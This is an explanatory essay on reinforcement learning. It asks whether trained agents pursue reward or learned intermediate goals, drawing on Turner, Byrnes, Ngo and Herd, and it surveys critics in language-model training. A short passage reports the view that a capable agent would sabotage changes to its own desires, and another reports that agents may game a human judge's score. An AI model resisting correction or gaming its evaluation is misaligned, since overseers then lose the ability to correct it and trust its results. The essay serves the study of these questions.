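In a test on artificial paths across a 20-by-20 grid, the method assigned a 0.9999 probability of coming from an agent to paths that went efficiently to the goal's old location. The probability was about 0.07 for paths that wandered at random until they happened on the old route. But the devices in this comparison could observe only the type of cell in front of them, so the method ruled out very simple habits but not a habit of approaching any visible key. The calculation also becomes impractical in larger games.

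Switching learning back on would show whether the preference for spare keys was merely de facto. Shah and colleagues ran one experiment in which learning never stopped, although it involved an object that gave reward directly. Their agent got a reward for each tree it chopped, and trees grew back more slowly when few were left. It first learned to chop so fast that it destroyed nearly all of them, then got almost no reward for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. In a version where the regrowth rate could fall to zero, the trees died out for good and the agent never recovered, because no change in its behavior could bring them back.

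### What an update strengthens

Alex Turner gives a reason to expect agents that seek keys rather than reward. His argument in *Reward is not the optimization target* begins with what the learning rule does. After a reward, it changes the network so that certain kinds of action become more likely in certain kinds of situation. Over many updates, this shapes the computations that produce the agent's actions. (Turner originally wrote that reward reinforces the computations that came before it, but he corrected this in November 2022 because it isn't true of policy gradients in general.)

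The next premise is that those computations need not include predictions of reward. When a robot that gets a reward for putting rubbish in a bin acts, its network is probably processing the rubbish, the bin and the movement of its arm. It need not predict that the action will bring reward, just as it need not predict that the walls will be blue in a room where they always are. The updates therefore tend to build up the ability to find rubbish and throw it away, and they build up reward-seeking mainly if predictions of reward were already guiding the robot's choices.

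Training selects for policies that get a lot of reward, but Turner argues that it selects just as strongly for anything that always goes along with reward. If the goal is the only red object in training, selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects. He compares this to evolution, which selected for reproductive success but did not produce people who care about it above all else.

Turner's remaining premise is that real agents don't try every relevant option, although the proofs that a learning method finds the policy with the most reward assume they do. An agent that already cared about clearing rubbish might also foresee that pressing its reward button would train it to press the button again instead of clearing rubbish, and so leave the button alone. Turner concludes that reward probably won't be the main thing a trained policy seeks, but he expects some weaker attraction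 to it.

The argument about reward also applies to the advantage. When the critic's higher estimate for the Depot first trains the actor to leave Start, the update strengthens whatever in the actor led it to take the Depot road. As long as the Goal always gives reward, "go to the Depot" and "go to the Depot if the Goal gives reward" produce the same action and earn the same advantage. Training therefore doesn't favor the conditional rule, and a simple network may well learn the unconditional one.

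This explanation of the keys and shields is plausible, but the experiments don't test Turner's premises individually. The experiments show which objects the agents approached, but not which computations the updates strengthened.

### Replies on behalf of reward

In the comments on the essay, Paul Christiano objects that a policy of choosing whatever is expected to bring reward will tend to outperform a policy of completing the task. If so, training should favour the reward-seeking policy over time. He doubts that limited exploration prevents this unless reward and task completion match perfectly in practice. For example, an agent rewarded by a human judge might often do slightly better by predicting the judge's score than by doing the task as intended.

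Steve Byrnes, another commenter, thinks the outcome is less certain. If task completion and reward coincide in the first few examples, an agent might come to want either or both. If it came to want task completion and was clever enough, it might avoid the experiences that would teach it to want reward. Byrnes would therefore weaken Turner's claim to say only that an agent won't necessarily try to maximize reward. Lukas Finnveden finds Byrnes's scenario plausible if reward departs from the task only in a few extreme situations, but less plausible if there are always small differences, since each gives training another chance to favour reward.

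Jacob Cannell questions the premise about the reward button. He argues that an agent that can predict how a reward will change its future behaviour can also predict the reward, and should go and get it. Turner answers that people recognised vices as self-reinforcing long before they knew anything about the brain's reward circuitry.

In September 2023, Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods such as PPO. This limit may not be enough, because a policy-gradient method can train a policy that itself learns from reward. Suppose each run consists of ten trips from Start, and the agent's inputs include a memory of the rewards from earlier trips. The Goal gives its usual reward in half the runs and no reward on any trip in the other half. The agent can find out which kind of run it is in only by going to the Goal.

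If it always takes the Depot road, it gets a return of 0.9 per trip in half the runs, for an average of 4.5 per run. (This adds up the returns from separate trips without further discounting.) If it tries the Depot road once and goes to the Stall for the other nine trips when the Goal is empty, its average is

0.5 × (10 × 0.9) + 0.5 × (9 × 0.2) = 5.4

Training therefore favours the policy that switches. If the researcher then freezes its parameters and the Goal is empty, the agent goes to the Stall after one wasted trip. A frozen policy without memory would keep going to the Depot in every run.

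Such a policy may still have learned only a narrow rule about empty Goals. An unfamiliar change, such as a third road that suddenly gave more reward than the other two, would show whether it seeks reward more generally. Training on many different tasks could make a general rule more likely, because trying whatever has recently given reward would help in all of them. Turner similarly notes that training on a broad range of tasks might reinforce reward-based thinking, while reinforcing each task-specific habit only in its own context.

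The agent with the misleading partner shows that a policy can receive its past reward as an input without learning to respond to it. Following a reliable partner had always worked in training, so the agent had little reason to learn to respond when rewards turned negative. An agent that had met many unreliable partners might have stopped following after the first penalty. Whether a trained policy responds to reward, to a partner or to keys therefore depends on which differences mattered during training, and can't be determined just from knowing that the method was PPO.

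Unlike an agent with a habit, an inner reward-seeker would also collect keys only while they led to reward, provided it could learn when they stopped doing so. Turner's argument, if correct, makes lasting preferences for keys more likely, while the replies make it more likely that a capable policy treats keys as a means to an end.

### Two heads on one trunk

Researchers also disagree about how far an actor and its critic will share goals, and whether this depends on the network architecture. One view is that an actor and critic built as two outputs, or heads, on a shared trunk should agree more than separate networks do. If the trunk has no feature that distinguishes the coin from the end wall, neither head can treat them differently.

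An opposing view is that whether the actor and critic share features matters less than the training signal. Even a separate actor learns from the critic's errors, so if the critic overrates a state during training, the actor may learn to seek that state.

In their CoinRun experiment, Langosco and colleagues used a single trunk for the actor and critic heads, yet the actor kept moving right while the critic's estimates were highest at the wall. This is evidence that sharing a trunk does not guarantee shared goals. They attribute the difference to different inductive biases, meaning tendencies to learn some patterns more easily than others. They also note that such a mismatch could lead a policy to the wrong goal even if its critic had learned the correct values.

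Actor and critic heads can diverge even when they share the same input. Suppose the trunk supplies one number, d, the distance to the wall, which becomes negative beyond it. The actor moves right with probability 0.98 for every d, and the critic's estimate is 10 − 0.05|d|. Both heads work well in training, where d is never negative. If the agent goes 20 steps past the wall, the critic's estimate falls from 10 at the wall to 9, but the actor still moves right with probability 0.98.

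The critic could also have learned 10 − 0.05d, which gives the same values wherever d is positive. Its estimate 20 steps past the wall would then be 11, and it would appear to share the actor's goal of moving right. Both critics fit the training data equally well, so whether the actor and critic agree beyond the wall depends on how each head extrapolates. Langosco and colleagues did not compare shared and separate networks, so their results don't show how much the layout matters on average.

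### Looking for value inside the network

Behaviour can't always show whether a policy chooses actions by estimating value or by following a simpler rule, so researchers can also look inside the network. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues made attribution maps, which mark the parts of the screen where a small change would most affect the critic's estimate. The maps highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin.

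The maps were hard to interpret in detail. Some seemed to show that a dangerous buzzsaw raised the estimate when it should have lowered it, so the researchers ignored the direction of each effect and looked only at its strength. They also acknowledged that, from the maps alone, the coin might still matter somewhat. Comparing images with and without a coin gave a clearer answer because it directly measured the coin's effect.

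Both methods examined the critic's output. A researcher can look for value in the part of the network that chooses actions by training a probe, a small function trained to recover some quantity from the network's internal activity. In an agent whose policy and critic share a trunk, the critic's head already computes value from the trunk's activity, so a successful probe of the trunk would be unsurprising. As with the chess concepts in AlphaZero's network, it also wouldn't show that the policy acts on the information.

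Finding that a separate actor encodes value would be more informative, but the encoding could still be a by-product. On a straight road where the Goal is k steps away and gives a reward of 1, the value is 0.9^(k−1). A probe could calculate this from any actor that encoded distance, even if the actor used distance only to decide when to turn.

A better test is to change the internal estimate and see whether the choice changes. Suppose a probe of the actor at Start finds 0.9 for the Depot road and 0.2 for the Stall. The researcher could alter the network's activity to lower the figure for the Depot road to 0.1, while disturbing the rest as little as possible. An actor that compared the two figures would now go to the Stall. If the actor still took the Depot road, it would not be using the number the probe found to make this choice.

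## Agents that choose by consulting a learned value function

Some agents are programmed to compare values when choosing an action, whereas researchers have to probe a trained actor to find out whether it does this. An agent programmed this way keeps its value function after training and consults it before each action, so an outdated estimate can determine where the agent goes, though it would have no effect in an unused critic.

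### Taking the action with the highest value

The simplest agent of this kind is the TD learner from the devaluation test. Like DQN, it usually takes the action with the highest stored value. Lowering its value for the Depot road from 0.9 to 0.1, below the Stall's 0.2, would send it to the Stall on its next trip.

Another design stores values for states and uses a model to predict where each action leads. It scores an action as r + γV(s′), the predicted reward plus the discounted value of the next state. With a correct V(Depot) of 1, going from the Depot to the Goal scores 1 and staying for a step scores 0.9, so the agent moves on, as does an actor trained with a correct critic.

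If V(Depot) were inflated to 1.2, staying would score 1.08 and the agent would stay. If it were still learning with a step size of 0.5, the first step spent there would lower V(Depot) to 1.14 and the second to 1.083. Staying would then score about 0.97, so the agent would leave. An agent that had stopped learning would stay forever.

### Value at the search horizon

A planner can also look several steps ahead. It uses its model to follow a course of action for n steps, adds up the predicted rewards, and lets the value function stand in for everything after that:

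r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ^(n−1)r_n + γ^n V(s_n)

A planner can score a sequence of actions by adding the rewards it predicts along the way to the learned value of the last state it considers, called its horizon. This sum has the same form as a multi-step learning target, but the planner uses it to choose an action. AlphaZero searches in roughly this way. It explores a tree of possible continuations, mostly the promising ones, and uses a learned value function to score the positions at the edge of the tree. MuZero, a later program, does the same with a model it has learned.

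Suppose the Goal stops giving a reward. The planner's model includes this, but V(Depot) is still 1 from earlier training.

| Horizon | Score for the Depot road | Score for the Stall | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | 0.2 | Depot |
| Two steps | 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 0 = 0 | 0.2 | Stall |

The two planners have the same model and value function. The one-step planner goes to the Depot because its search stops before reaching the part of the model that shows the Goal is empty. The longer search replaces the stored value with the real outcome.

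A longer horizon helps much less if the agent can wait at the Depot. A two-step planner can then consider going to the Depot and staying there, which scores 0.81 × 1 = 0.81. With a horizon of n steps, the same plan scores 0.9^n, which is 0.206 at 15 steps and 0.185 at 16, so the planner needs a horizon of at least 16 steps to prefer the Stall. With a horizon of 15, it still goes to the Depot and waits, even though its search has covered the empty Goal and every other way of leaving the Depot.

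The designer meant V(Depot) as a forecast of reward, but in this calculation it has the same effect as a reward for being at the Depot on the last step. As long as nothing updates V(Depot), being at the Depot is an end in itself for the planner. This meets the strict definition of a terminal preference, because the planner seeks the Depot even though, in its own model, the Depot leads to nothing.

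Some planners can find such a mistake without leaving Start. MuZero predicts the reward for each step as well as the value of each state, and Steve Byrnes's *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* explains why having both helps. A sharp drop in value along an imagined path could mean either that the agent expects a reward at that step or that its values are inconsistent, and the predicted reward shows which. Between the Depot and the Goal, value drops from 1 to 0. A predicted reward of 1 would account for the drop, but a predicted reward of 0 gives the imagined step a TD error of −1, so the agent can lower V(Depot) before it sets out. If the reward prediction is also out of date, it can still match the values, and only a real visit to the Goal will show that both are wrong.

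### Deep search with old values

Deeper search relies less on the value function, but it can reach states further from anything the agent met in training. The linear fuel critic shows the danger. Its formula, 0.5 + 0.5 × fuel, was correct for tanks with 0 or 1 unit, and no state is worth more than 1. Suppose a planner with one unit and a very large tank uses this formula at its horizon. Leaving now scores 1, while loading a unit at every step until the horizon scores 0.9^n × (1 + 0.5n).

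| Horizon in steps | Score for loading fuel until the horizon |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.35 |
| 3 | 1.82 |
| 8 | 2.15 |
| 16 | 1.67 |
| 24 | 1.04 |
| 25 | 0.97 |

Searching further ahead, up to about eight steps, makes the useless fuel look more attractive, because the search reaches fuller tanks and the formula overrates fuller tanks more. The planner leaves immediately only if its horizon is at least 25 steps. With a shorter horizon it never leaves, because the tank is fuller each time it replans and loading more fuel scores even higher. Without discounting, it would never leave, whatever its horizon.

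The value function can also come from training on a different reward. If an engineer gives the planner a new reward function but keeps the old values, the planner pursues the new reward up to its planning horizon and the old one beyond it. Values learned from a worse policy can make the planner undervalue a state. The agent that went on to the Goal only half the time learned a V(Depot) of 0.5. A one-step planner using that value would choose a Stall that gave 0.6 over the Depot road, although it could get 0.9 by taking the road.

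In all these cases the search works correctly. A better search would make the planner more skilful at reaching the states that the value function overrates, so skilful planning is not evidence that the planner's goal is the reward.

### When a step acquires a value of its own

Byrnes thinks that the human brain is a planner with a learned value function, and that people may build advanced AI the same way. His essay describes such a system as an agent with desires and a "little demon" that edits them. If the agent's desire for something is 10 points but the reward turns out to be −5, the demon lowers that desire. The demon doesn't understand the world, so it follows rules of thumb, such as adjusting whatever the agent was thinking about when the mismatch appeared. The agent plans using its current desires, which need not include a desire for reward.

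Byrnes sees no deep distinction in the brain's algorithms between instrumental and final preferences. A high-value thought has the same effect on what a person does next, whatever gave it that value. When Byrnes first had a smartphone, taking it out of his pocket appealed to him only because he could then check Twitter. After enough repetitions, credit assignment (the process that determines what gets credit for a reward) had attached value to taking out the phone itself, and he found himself doing it without knowing why.

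His evidence is mostly introspection, but a stored value does behave like this. A one-step planner at Start looks up the Depot's value, 1, but not where that value came from. Byrnes suggests, while brainstorming, that an AI system could record the origins of its values. One link would run from an innate drive to Twitter and another from Twitter to the phone. The links probably wouldn't affect the system's behaviour, but they would help people interpret it. Byrnes also describes brains as making several predictions, such as whether a plan will lead to eating, before combining them into one judgement. In an AI system built this way, an observer could see which prediction made a plan attractive, much as with successor features.

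Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, goes further and calls the instrumental–terminal distinction confused. He compares values to genes. Plants keep the genes for chlorophyll because those genes came early, and replacing them now would break everything that depends on chlorophyll. So many later genes help plants pass them on that they can be mistaken for evolution's ultimate goal. Ngo suggests that people similarly start with a few values and develop strategies for achieving them, and that these strategies become entrenched and give rise to further strategies. He would describe a mind by which goals have power over which others, and how easily each could be replaced, without calling any of them terminal.

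One reply to Ngo is that the distinction between instrumental and terminal goals still predicts how people respond to new information. Someone who eats spinach only because it is healthy will stop on learning that it isn't, but someone who likes the taste still has a reason to eat it. Another reply is that many people never come to love their jobs, however long they work as a means to something else, yet they can love other things the first time they try them. A third reply compares goals to the staff of a growing company. The founders hire people to help and usually dismiss those who don't, although some become hard to dismiss. If the founders could prevent this without any downside, they presumably would. Ngo answers that a mind can't create a new goal without making it terminal to some degree, just as a company can't hire people without giving them some influence over its culture.

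A more basic objection to both accounts is that, if learning continues, TD updates should reduce any value that no longer predicts reward. Byrnes accepts this. In his example, a woman who has always liked jazz becomes depressed and finds that the music no longer gives her pleasure. She turns it off, and also learns that it isn't worth turning on in that mood. By this reasoning, the phone habit is only a de facto terminal preference and should fade if Twitter closes.

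But an acquired value can last in several ways. The simplest is that it may still predict reward. Byrnes describes credit assignment as "finders keepers", because once one thing predicts a reward accurately, no error remains to give credit to anything else. Ngo's crystallized strategies could persist for this reason, which is also why the TD learner kept to the Depot road in the bypass test. Ngo's account is weaker when the Goal stops giving reward, because the values that depend on it then fall one after another, and the TD update does nothing to preserve the ones learned first.

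An agent may also avoid the experience that would correct its value estimate. With a step size of 0.5, V(Depot) halves each time the agent goes on to the empty Goal. If the agent waits at the Depot instead, the target is 0.9 × V(Depot), so each step lowers the value by only 5% and halving it takes 14 steps. With a discount factor of 0.99 instead of 0.9, halving it would take 139 steps. Without discounting, the error would be V(Depot) − V(Depot) = 0, and the value would never change.

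Byrnes thinks something similar happens in the brain when a prediction's only target is itself. His example is a high-school student afraid of heights whose teacher told him to stand at the top of a tall ladder until the fear went away. He stayed terrified for more than ten minutes, and then the fear suddenly vanished. On Byrnes's account, the prediction of danger kept confirming itself until an innate circuit overrode it.

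Finally, a planner that understands how learning will change it may try to prevent the change. Byrnes wouldn't mind coming to prefer strawberry ice cream to chocolate, but he would mind very much if his brain gradually made him stop loving his children. He expects a capable agent to sabotage changes to its desires by default, unless it happens to endorse them. The objection from continued learning is therefore strongest for an agent that keeps visiting the states it values and can't foresee or control its own updates.

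### Are human preferences a critic's output?

In *Human preferences as RL critic values*, Seth Herd, who has worked on computational models of dopamine, proposes that what people call their values are value estimates in the technical sense. In his view, a critic in the brain estimates future reward from whatever a person is thinking about, including abstractions such as freedom. It also values temporary subgoals, such as writing one function of a larger program. Subgoals and lifelong values would then lie on a continuum, differing in how much value the critic gives them and in which contexts.

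Herd argues partly that people rarely follow a plan all the way to a material reward. They look a few steps ahead and judge the resulting situation, as chess players judge a position. This requires some way of making that judgement, which a critic could provide. Herd also cites brain scans in which money and social approval produce similar activity, and an experiment in which monkeys' dopamine neurons responded to advance information about a water reward even though the information couldn't affect the reward. He grants that none of this is direct proof. Most of the precise evidence comes from animals making short, simple predictions, and he is extrapolating from it.

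If Herd is right, engineers might be able to make an AI system value human flourishing, for example, by having it think about human flourishing and raising the critic's estimate for whatever is active in its network at the time. In the depot world, raising V(Depot) would redirect a short-sighted planner immediately, but it would also make that planner pursue the Depot for its own sake.

A commenter objected that he doesn't prefer heroin, even though it would strongly excite his reward system. He argued that his avoidance of it is learned behaviour stored in the actor, so a copy of his reward circuitry alone would misrepresent what he values. Herd replied that when people foresee an outcome before acting, the critic estimates how good it is. That estimate may be positive if they think only of the high, but it is negative if they also think of withdrawal and degradation. Herd conceded that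 the actor partly determines which consequences come to mind, and that people acting out of habit may not consult the critic at all.

The objection partly confuses reward with value. Heroin would bring a large reward if the commenter took it, but a critic that has never experienced the drug need not assign it a high value. Byrnes makes this point about cocaine, which he has never tried. He knows its effects would be intense, but imagining it leaves him mostly unmoved, because a critic learns much more from experience than from reading. The objection does show that a critic alone doesn't contain a person's preferences. The same values produced opposite choices in the one-step and two-step planners, so an engineer would also need to know what the system considers before it acts.

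### Reward as a signal and reward as an end

If values are estimates of future reward, what counts as reward for a person affects which of their preferences are merely instrumental. De Font-Reaulx's symposium talk *Evidentialism about Reward* (2026) compares two accounts of what reward is. One is nativism, which identifies reward with innate signals from things like food, sex and bodily harm. These signals are simple enough to drive TD learning. But on this view, science and love are only means to such signals, and the best possible life would consist of pressing a button that produced them.

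The other answer identifies reward with achieving goals that a person has acquired, such as proving a theorem or seeing one's children flourish. The set-points that Juechems and Summerfield proposed for savings or status fall under this answer. It fits better with what people say they want for its own sake. But if people acquire goals by learning from reward, and reward comes only from achieving acquired goals, the account has trouble explaining where the first acquired goal came from. It also gives proving a theorem the same role as tasting something sweet, although the two seem to work very differently.

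In standard reinforcement learning, reward is both what the agent aims at and the evidence it learns from. De Font-Reaulx proposes separating these roles. On his account, the mind aims at a hidden quantity he calls basic value, and it uses the innate reward signal only as evidence to estimate that quantity, as it uses light on the retina to estimate distance. Pressing a button that triggers the signal would then be like creating an optical illusion, which a person who knows the cause can discount. People can also revise a value by reasoning. Someone who wants a doughnut and then reads that it has 600 calories may want it less, without first eating one and being disappointed.

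On this account, TD learning finds the right values if the signal equals basic value on average at every step. If reaching the Goal has a basic value of 1 and the signal is 0 or 2 with equal chance, V(Depot) still averages 1. But suppose the signal is also 0.3 for each step at the Depot, where the basic value is 0. The discounted signals from staying forever then add up to 0.3/(1 − 0.9) = 3, so the agent stays. De Font-Reaulx's example of such a mismatch is a mind that aims at healthy eating but gets its signal from sugar.

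He concludes that no state has terminal or instrumental value full stop, since every motivation is an attempt to track expected basic value. On his view, a liking for tea could therefore be mistaken, though people ordinarily think that such a liking can't be accurate or inaccurate.

The main difficulty is explaining how a mind could discover such a mistake, because the hypotheses "the Depot is worthless and its signal is misleading" and "the Depot is worth 0.3" predict exactly the same signals. Reading about calories helps only someone whose mind already connects basic value with health. De Font-Reaulx responds to a related worry by arguing that basic value is defined by its role in regulating motivation, so it need not exist in the outside world. This explains what basic value does in the mind, but not which of the two hypotheses a mind should believe.

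### Planning that nobody built in

An agent can also learn to plan without a built-in model or search procedure. The clearest evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent with a recurrent network, which carries activity forward from one step to the next. The network processes each screen three times before it outputs a move.

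The researchers trained one set of probes on a Sokoban agent to predict, for each square, the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, if it ever did. A second set predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square. The probes were much more accurate when given the network's activity than when given the raw screen. The predicted moves formed routes that grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. These routes became more accurate when the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found that such a network's plan predicted its moves about 50 steps ahead. Their agent also paced in cycles at the start of a level, which gave it extra time to compute.

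Bush and colleagues then changed the plan to see whether the behaviour changed. They built levels with a short route and a long one, and altered the network's activity so that it represented the long route as the plan. When the routes were for the agent, it took the long one and solved the level in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer they altered. Random changes of similar size succeeded about 30% of the time. When the routes were for a box, altering the best layer succeeded in 81% of cases, against 4% for random changes. The plans therefore guided the agent's moves and were not just a by-product that the probes could read.

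Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism in a closely related network. They found sets of units, which they call path channels, that cover the whole board. High activity at a square means that a box or the agent will move from there in a particular direction. Learned connections extend a route one square at a time. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activity, which spreads back along a route and erases it. When two routes conflict, the stronger one suppresses the other. Removing the path channels' memory of earlier steps lowered the share of levels solved by about 58%, compared with about 10% for the other channels. There were fewer of the other channels, but removing an equal number of path channels still lowered the share by 41%.

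The path channels partly resemble action values, because they hold a rating for each direction of movement at each square and these ratings affect what the agent does. But Taufeeque and colleagues note that the channels do not track the return. Each step in Sokoban has a reward of -0.1, so a longer route should have a lower value, yet the channels' activity does not weaken with distance. The agent usually takes the shorter route because that route connects a box to a target first. The researchers used this to make the agent choose the longer of two routes. The network also has a separate output that estimates value for training, which they think probably works by counting the active squares.

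The network also computes the ratings from the board during play rather than caching them, so a square on the way to a target has a high rating only while the route through it looks usable. Bush and colleagues showed examples of their agent changing its plan when walls appeared or disappeared, which never happened in the training levels. An agent that treats intermediate states as means to an end behaves this way, and the examples show that training with a critic need not produce attachment to those states.

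The network does store the wiring that starts routes at boxes and targets. If putting a box on a target stopped giving a reward, the frozen network would get no signal of the change through this mechanism and would presumably keep planning routes to the targets. The evidence comes mainly from one kind of network whose layout matches the puzzle's grid, although Taufeeque and colleagues found the same mechanisms in four more networks they trained separately. Bush and colleagues also report signs of planning in a different architecture and in a simplified Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a general-purpose network would learn to plan in an arbitrary environment.

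## Critics and value estimates in the training of language models

The experiments so far involved animals, games, mazes and simulated robots, but developers also use reinforcement learning to train large language models. They train some of these models with a critic and others without one, so we can ask how much a critic contributes to the result.

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual set-up. The model is the policy, its state is the prompt plus everything written so far, and its action is the next token. Reward comes only at the end, for example 1 for a correct answer to a maths problem and 0 for a wrong one. A partly written answer is an intermediate state, and its value is the chance that the model will finish correctly if it continues to follow the same policy. An unfinished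 answer that already contains the key idea has a high value, like the Depot.

In longer tasks, the model also runs commands or uses other tools, and the state includes their output. An intermediate state, such as a half-repaired program that now passes most of its tests, can have a high value.

This kind of training usually does not discount future rewards. Without discounting, staying at the Depot for a step would not reduce the expected reward. Similarly, adding a sentence that leaves the chance of success unchanged does not reduce the model's expected reward unless the answer runs into a length limit. Kazemnejad and colleagues found that most steps in a model's reasoning make little or no difference to its chance of success.

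### Crediting steps and crediting whole answers

In PPO, the model writes an answer and the critic estimates the chance of success at each token. Generalized advantage estimation turns the changes in these estimates into an advantage for each token. Tokens with positive advantages become more likely, but PPO limits how much one round of updates can change their probabilities. The critic then trains on the answer's reward.

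GRPO, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in its 2024 DeepSeekMath paper, has no critic. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and the training program compares their rewards:

A = (r − average reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage. If two of four answers are correct, each token in the correct ones gets +1 and each token in the wrong ones gets −1. If all four are correct or all four are wrong, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the group. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, also test a variant called Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation.

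Suppose a model solves a problem half the time. In one attempt it restates the problem, finds the key identity, makes an arithmetic error and gives a wrong answer. The table shows the credit each step receives with an exact critic and without one.

| Step | Chance of success afterwards | PPO, λ = 0 | PPO, λ = 1 | Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restates the problem | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Finds the key identity | 0.9 | +0.4 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
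| Makes a slip | 0.1 | −0.8 | −0.9 | −0.5 |
| Gives the wrong answer | 0 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.5 |

PPO with λ = 0 rewards the good step and penalizes the slip, whereas Dr. GRPO penalizes all four steps equally. The intermediate values cancel, so the λ = 0 column adds up to −0.5. The critic has therefore divided the same total among the steps.

GRPO's credit also separates good steps from bad ones when averaged over many answers. Attempts that reach the identity succeed 90% of the time, against 50% overall, so with large groups the tokens that state it get an average credit of 0.9 − 0.5 = +0.4 under Dr. GRPO. An exact critic gives them the same +0.4 from a single attempt. A model trained without a critic can therefore still learn a habit of producing useful intermediate states, though it may take more attempts. *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) cites a related result, that GRPO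 implicitly computes a value-like quantity.

### Which methods developers use

Language-model training began with critics. According to *Le Critique* (2026), the critic was typically a copy of the language model that output a single number. A critic of that size needs a lot of memory. Kazemnejad and colleagues put the figure at 112 gigabytes for a model with 7 billion parameters, and *What Broke & Why* (2026) estimates that GRPO, which has no critic, saves close to half of a training run's memory.

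DeepSeek's 2025 reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, popularized the critic-free approach. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) describes its forerunner, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, as GRPO applied to a base model with rule-based rewards for accuracy and format. Since then, according to Wei and colleagues, open-source developers have largely abandoned critics. They cite memory savings, simpler code and the unreliability of value estimates. *APPO* (2026) lists several later methods, including DAPO from ByteDance and CISPO from the MiniMax-M1 project.

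Long tasks that involve tools have revived interest in critics, because GRPO has to wait for the slowest attempt in each group and some environments allow only one attempt. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes SAO, a method that uses a critic and one attempt per prompt. SAO reportedly helped train GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters, to carry out such tasks. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (Qi, Zhou and Lee, 2026) also describes training on one answer per prompt, and its critic-based method matched or beat a group-based one on maths problems.

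Training on a single attempt doesn't require a critic, however. *FlashREINFORCE* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the average reward of the whole batch instead of a critic's estimate, and kept training stable for 6,000 updates on a small model and 1,450 on a larger one. Both approaches are thus in current use for open models, but these papers don't establish what the companies with closed models do.

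### How accurate the critics are

Because a model can restart from any piece of text, researchers can check a critic's estimates directly. Kazemnejad and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter model finish each partial answer 256 times, and took the share of correct endings as the true value. They counted an estimate as correct if it was within 0.05 of that share. On competition maths problems, the critic's accuracy started low and gradually rose to 65%. When they used the critic to pick the best of five possible next steps, it did little better than chance for most of training. Its errors were larger later in an answer, perhaps because early steps look more like those it has trained on.

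The standard check had not revealed the problem. Explained variance measures how much of the variation in reward a critic accounts for, and these critics scored between 0.7 and 0.9, which normally indicates good training. One possible reason is that a critic can do well by recognizing hard problems. Suppose a model solves half its problems 95% of the time and the other half 5% of the time. A critic that outputs 0.95 or 0.05 for the whole of each answer has an explained variance of

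1 − (0.95 × 0.05) / (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.81

but its estimate never changes during an answer, so it can't distinguish a good step from a bad one.

VinePPO replaces the critic with sampled continuations. At each step the current policy writes nine, and their average reward serves as the value estimate, so no estimate goes out of date as the policy changes. These estimates were within 0.05 of the true value 70% to 90% of the time, and the method reached PPO's best score 1.5 to 3 times faster. They are least precise when the outcome is most uncertain, with a typical error of about 0.17 when the true chance of success is one half. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) adds that restarting from the text may not exactly reproduce the model's original internal state, so the averages are unbiased only for the restarting procedure.

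Other researchers have improved the critic instead. Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, studied why PPO made a model's reasoning shorter and its answers worse. Developers often start the critic from a reward model, which is trained to score only finished answers and gives low scores to unfinished ones. The critic's value estimates were therefore too low for the early parts of an answer, and the advantages of early tokens were too high.

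This can favour short answers. Suppose finishing now would succeed 30% of the time and continuing would succeed 50% of the time, but the critic values the unfinished answer at 0.1 now and 0.2 after another step. With λ = 0, finishing has an average error of 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 and continuing has an error of 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1, so the actor learns to finish too soon. It learns to avoid an intermediate state that the critic underrates, whereas in the fuel example it learned to seek one that the critic overrated.

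Yuan and colleagues also found that the usual λ of 0.95 weakened the reward signal in long answers. The target for a token 100 places before the end includes only 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, of the reward. They trained the critic in advance on answers from a fixed policy, then used λ = 1 for the critic and a lower λ for the actor. On problems from AIME, an American maths competition, their method scored 41.9, compared with 5.6 for ordinary PPO and 35.8 for GRPO under the same length limit.

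Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, went further by making the actor's λ depend on the length l of the answer:

λ = 1 − 1/(0.05 × l)

This gives 0.98 for an answer of 1,000 tokens and 0.998 for one of 10,000, so training relies less on each intermediate estimate when answers are longer. The researchers then removed parts of the method one at a time.

| Method | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
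| Ordinary PPO | 5 |
| VAPO without advance training of the critic | 11 |
| VAPO without separate λ for actor and critic | 33 |
| VAPO without length-dependent λ | 45 |
| GRPO, as DeepSeek reported it | 47 |
| DAPO | 50 |
| VAPO | 60 |

Most of VAPO's gain over PPO disappears when the critic starts untrained. Its lead over DAPO is harder to interpret because VAPO also includes changes unrelated to the critic. Removing any one of four such changes lowered the score by 5 to 14 points.

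SAO updates the critic twice for each update of the actor and keeps part of the critic's network fixed. It scored 29.8% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, against 27.0% for an improved GRPO. Replacing the critic with a running average of each prompt's recent rewards lowered the score on AIME 2025 from 97.3% to 79.8%. Qi and colleagues restrict the critic's predictions to the range of possible rewards, which would have prevented the linear fuel critic's overestimate. Their critic also has access to the reference answer, like the critics in *Le Critique*, but the policy doesn't.

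Wei and colleagues compared PPO and GRPO in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. They explain the results by how closely an update points in the direction of the true gradient, on a scale where 1 is exact:

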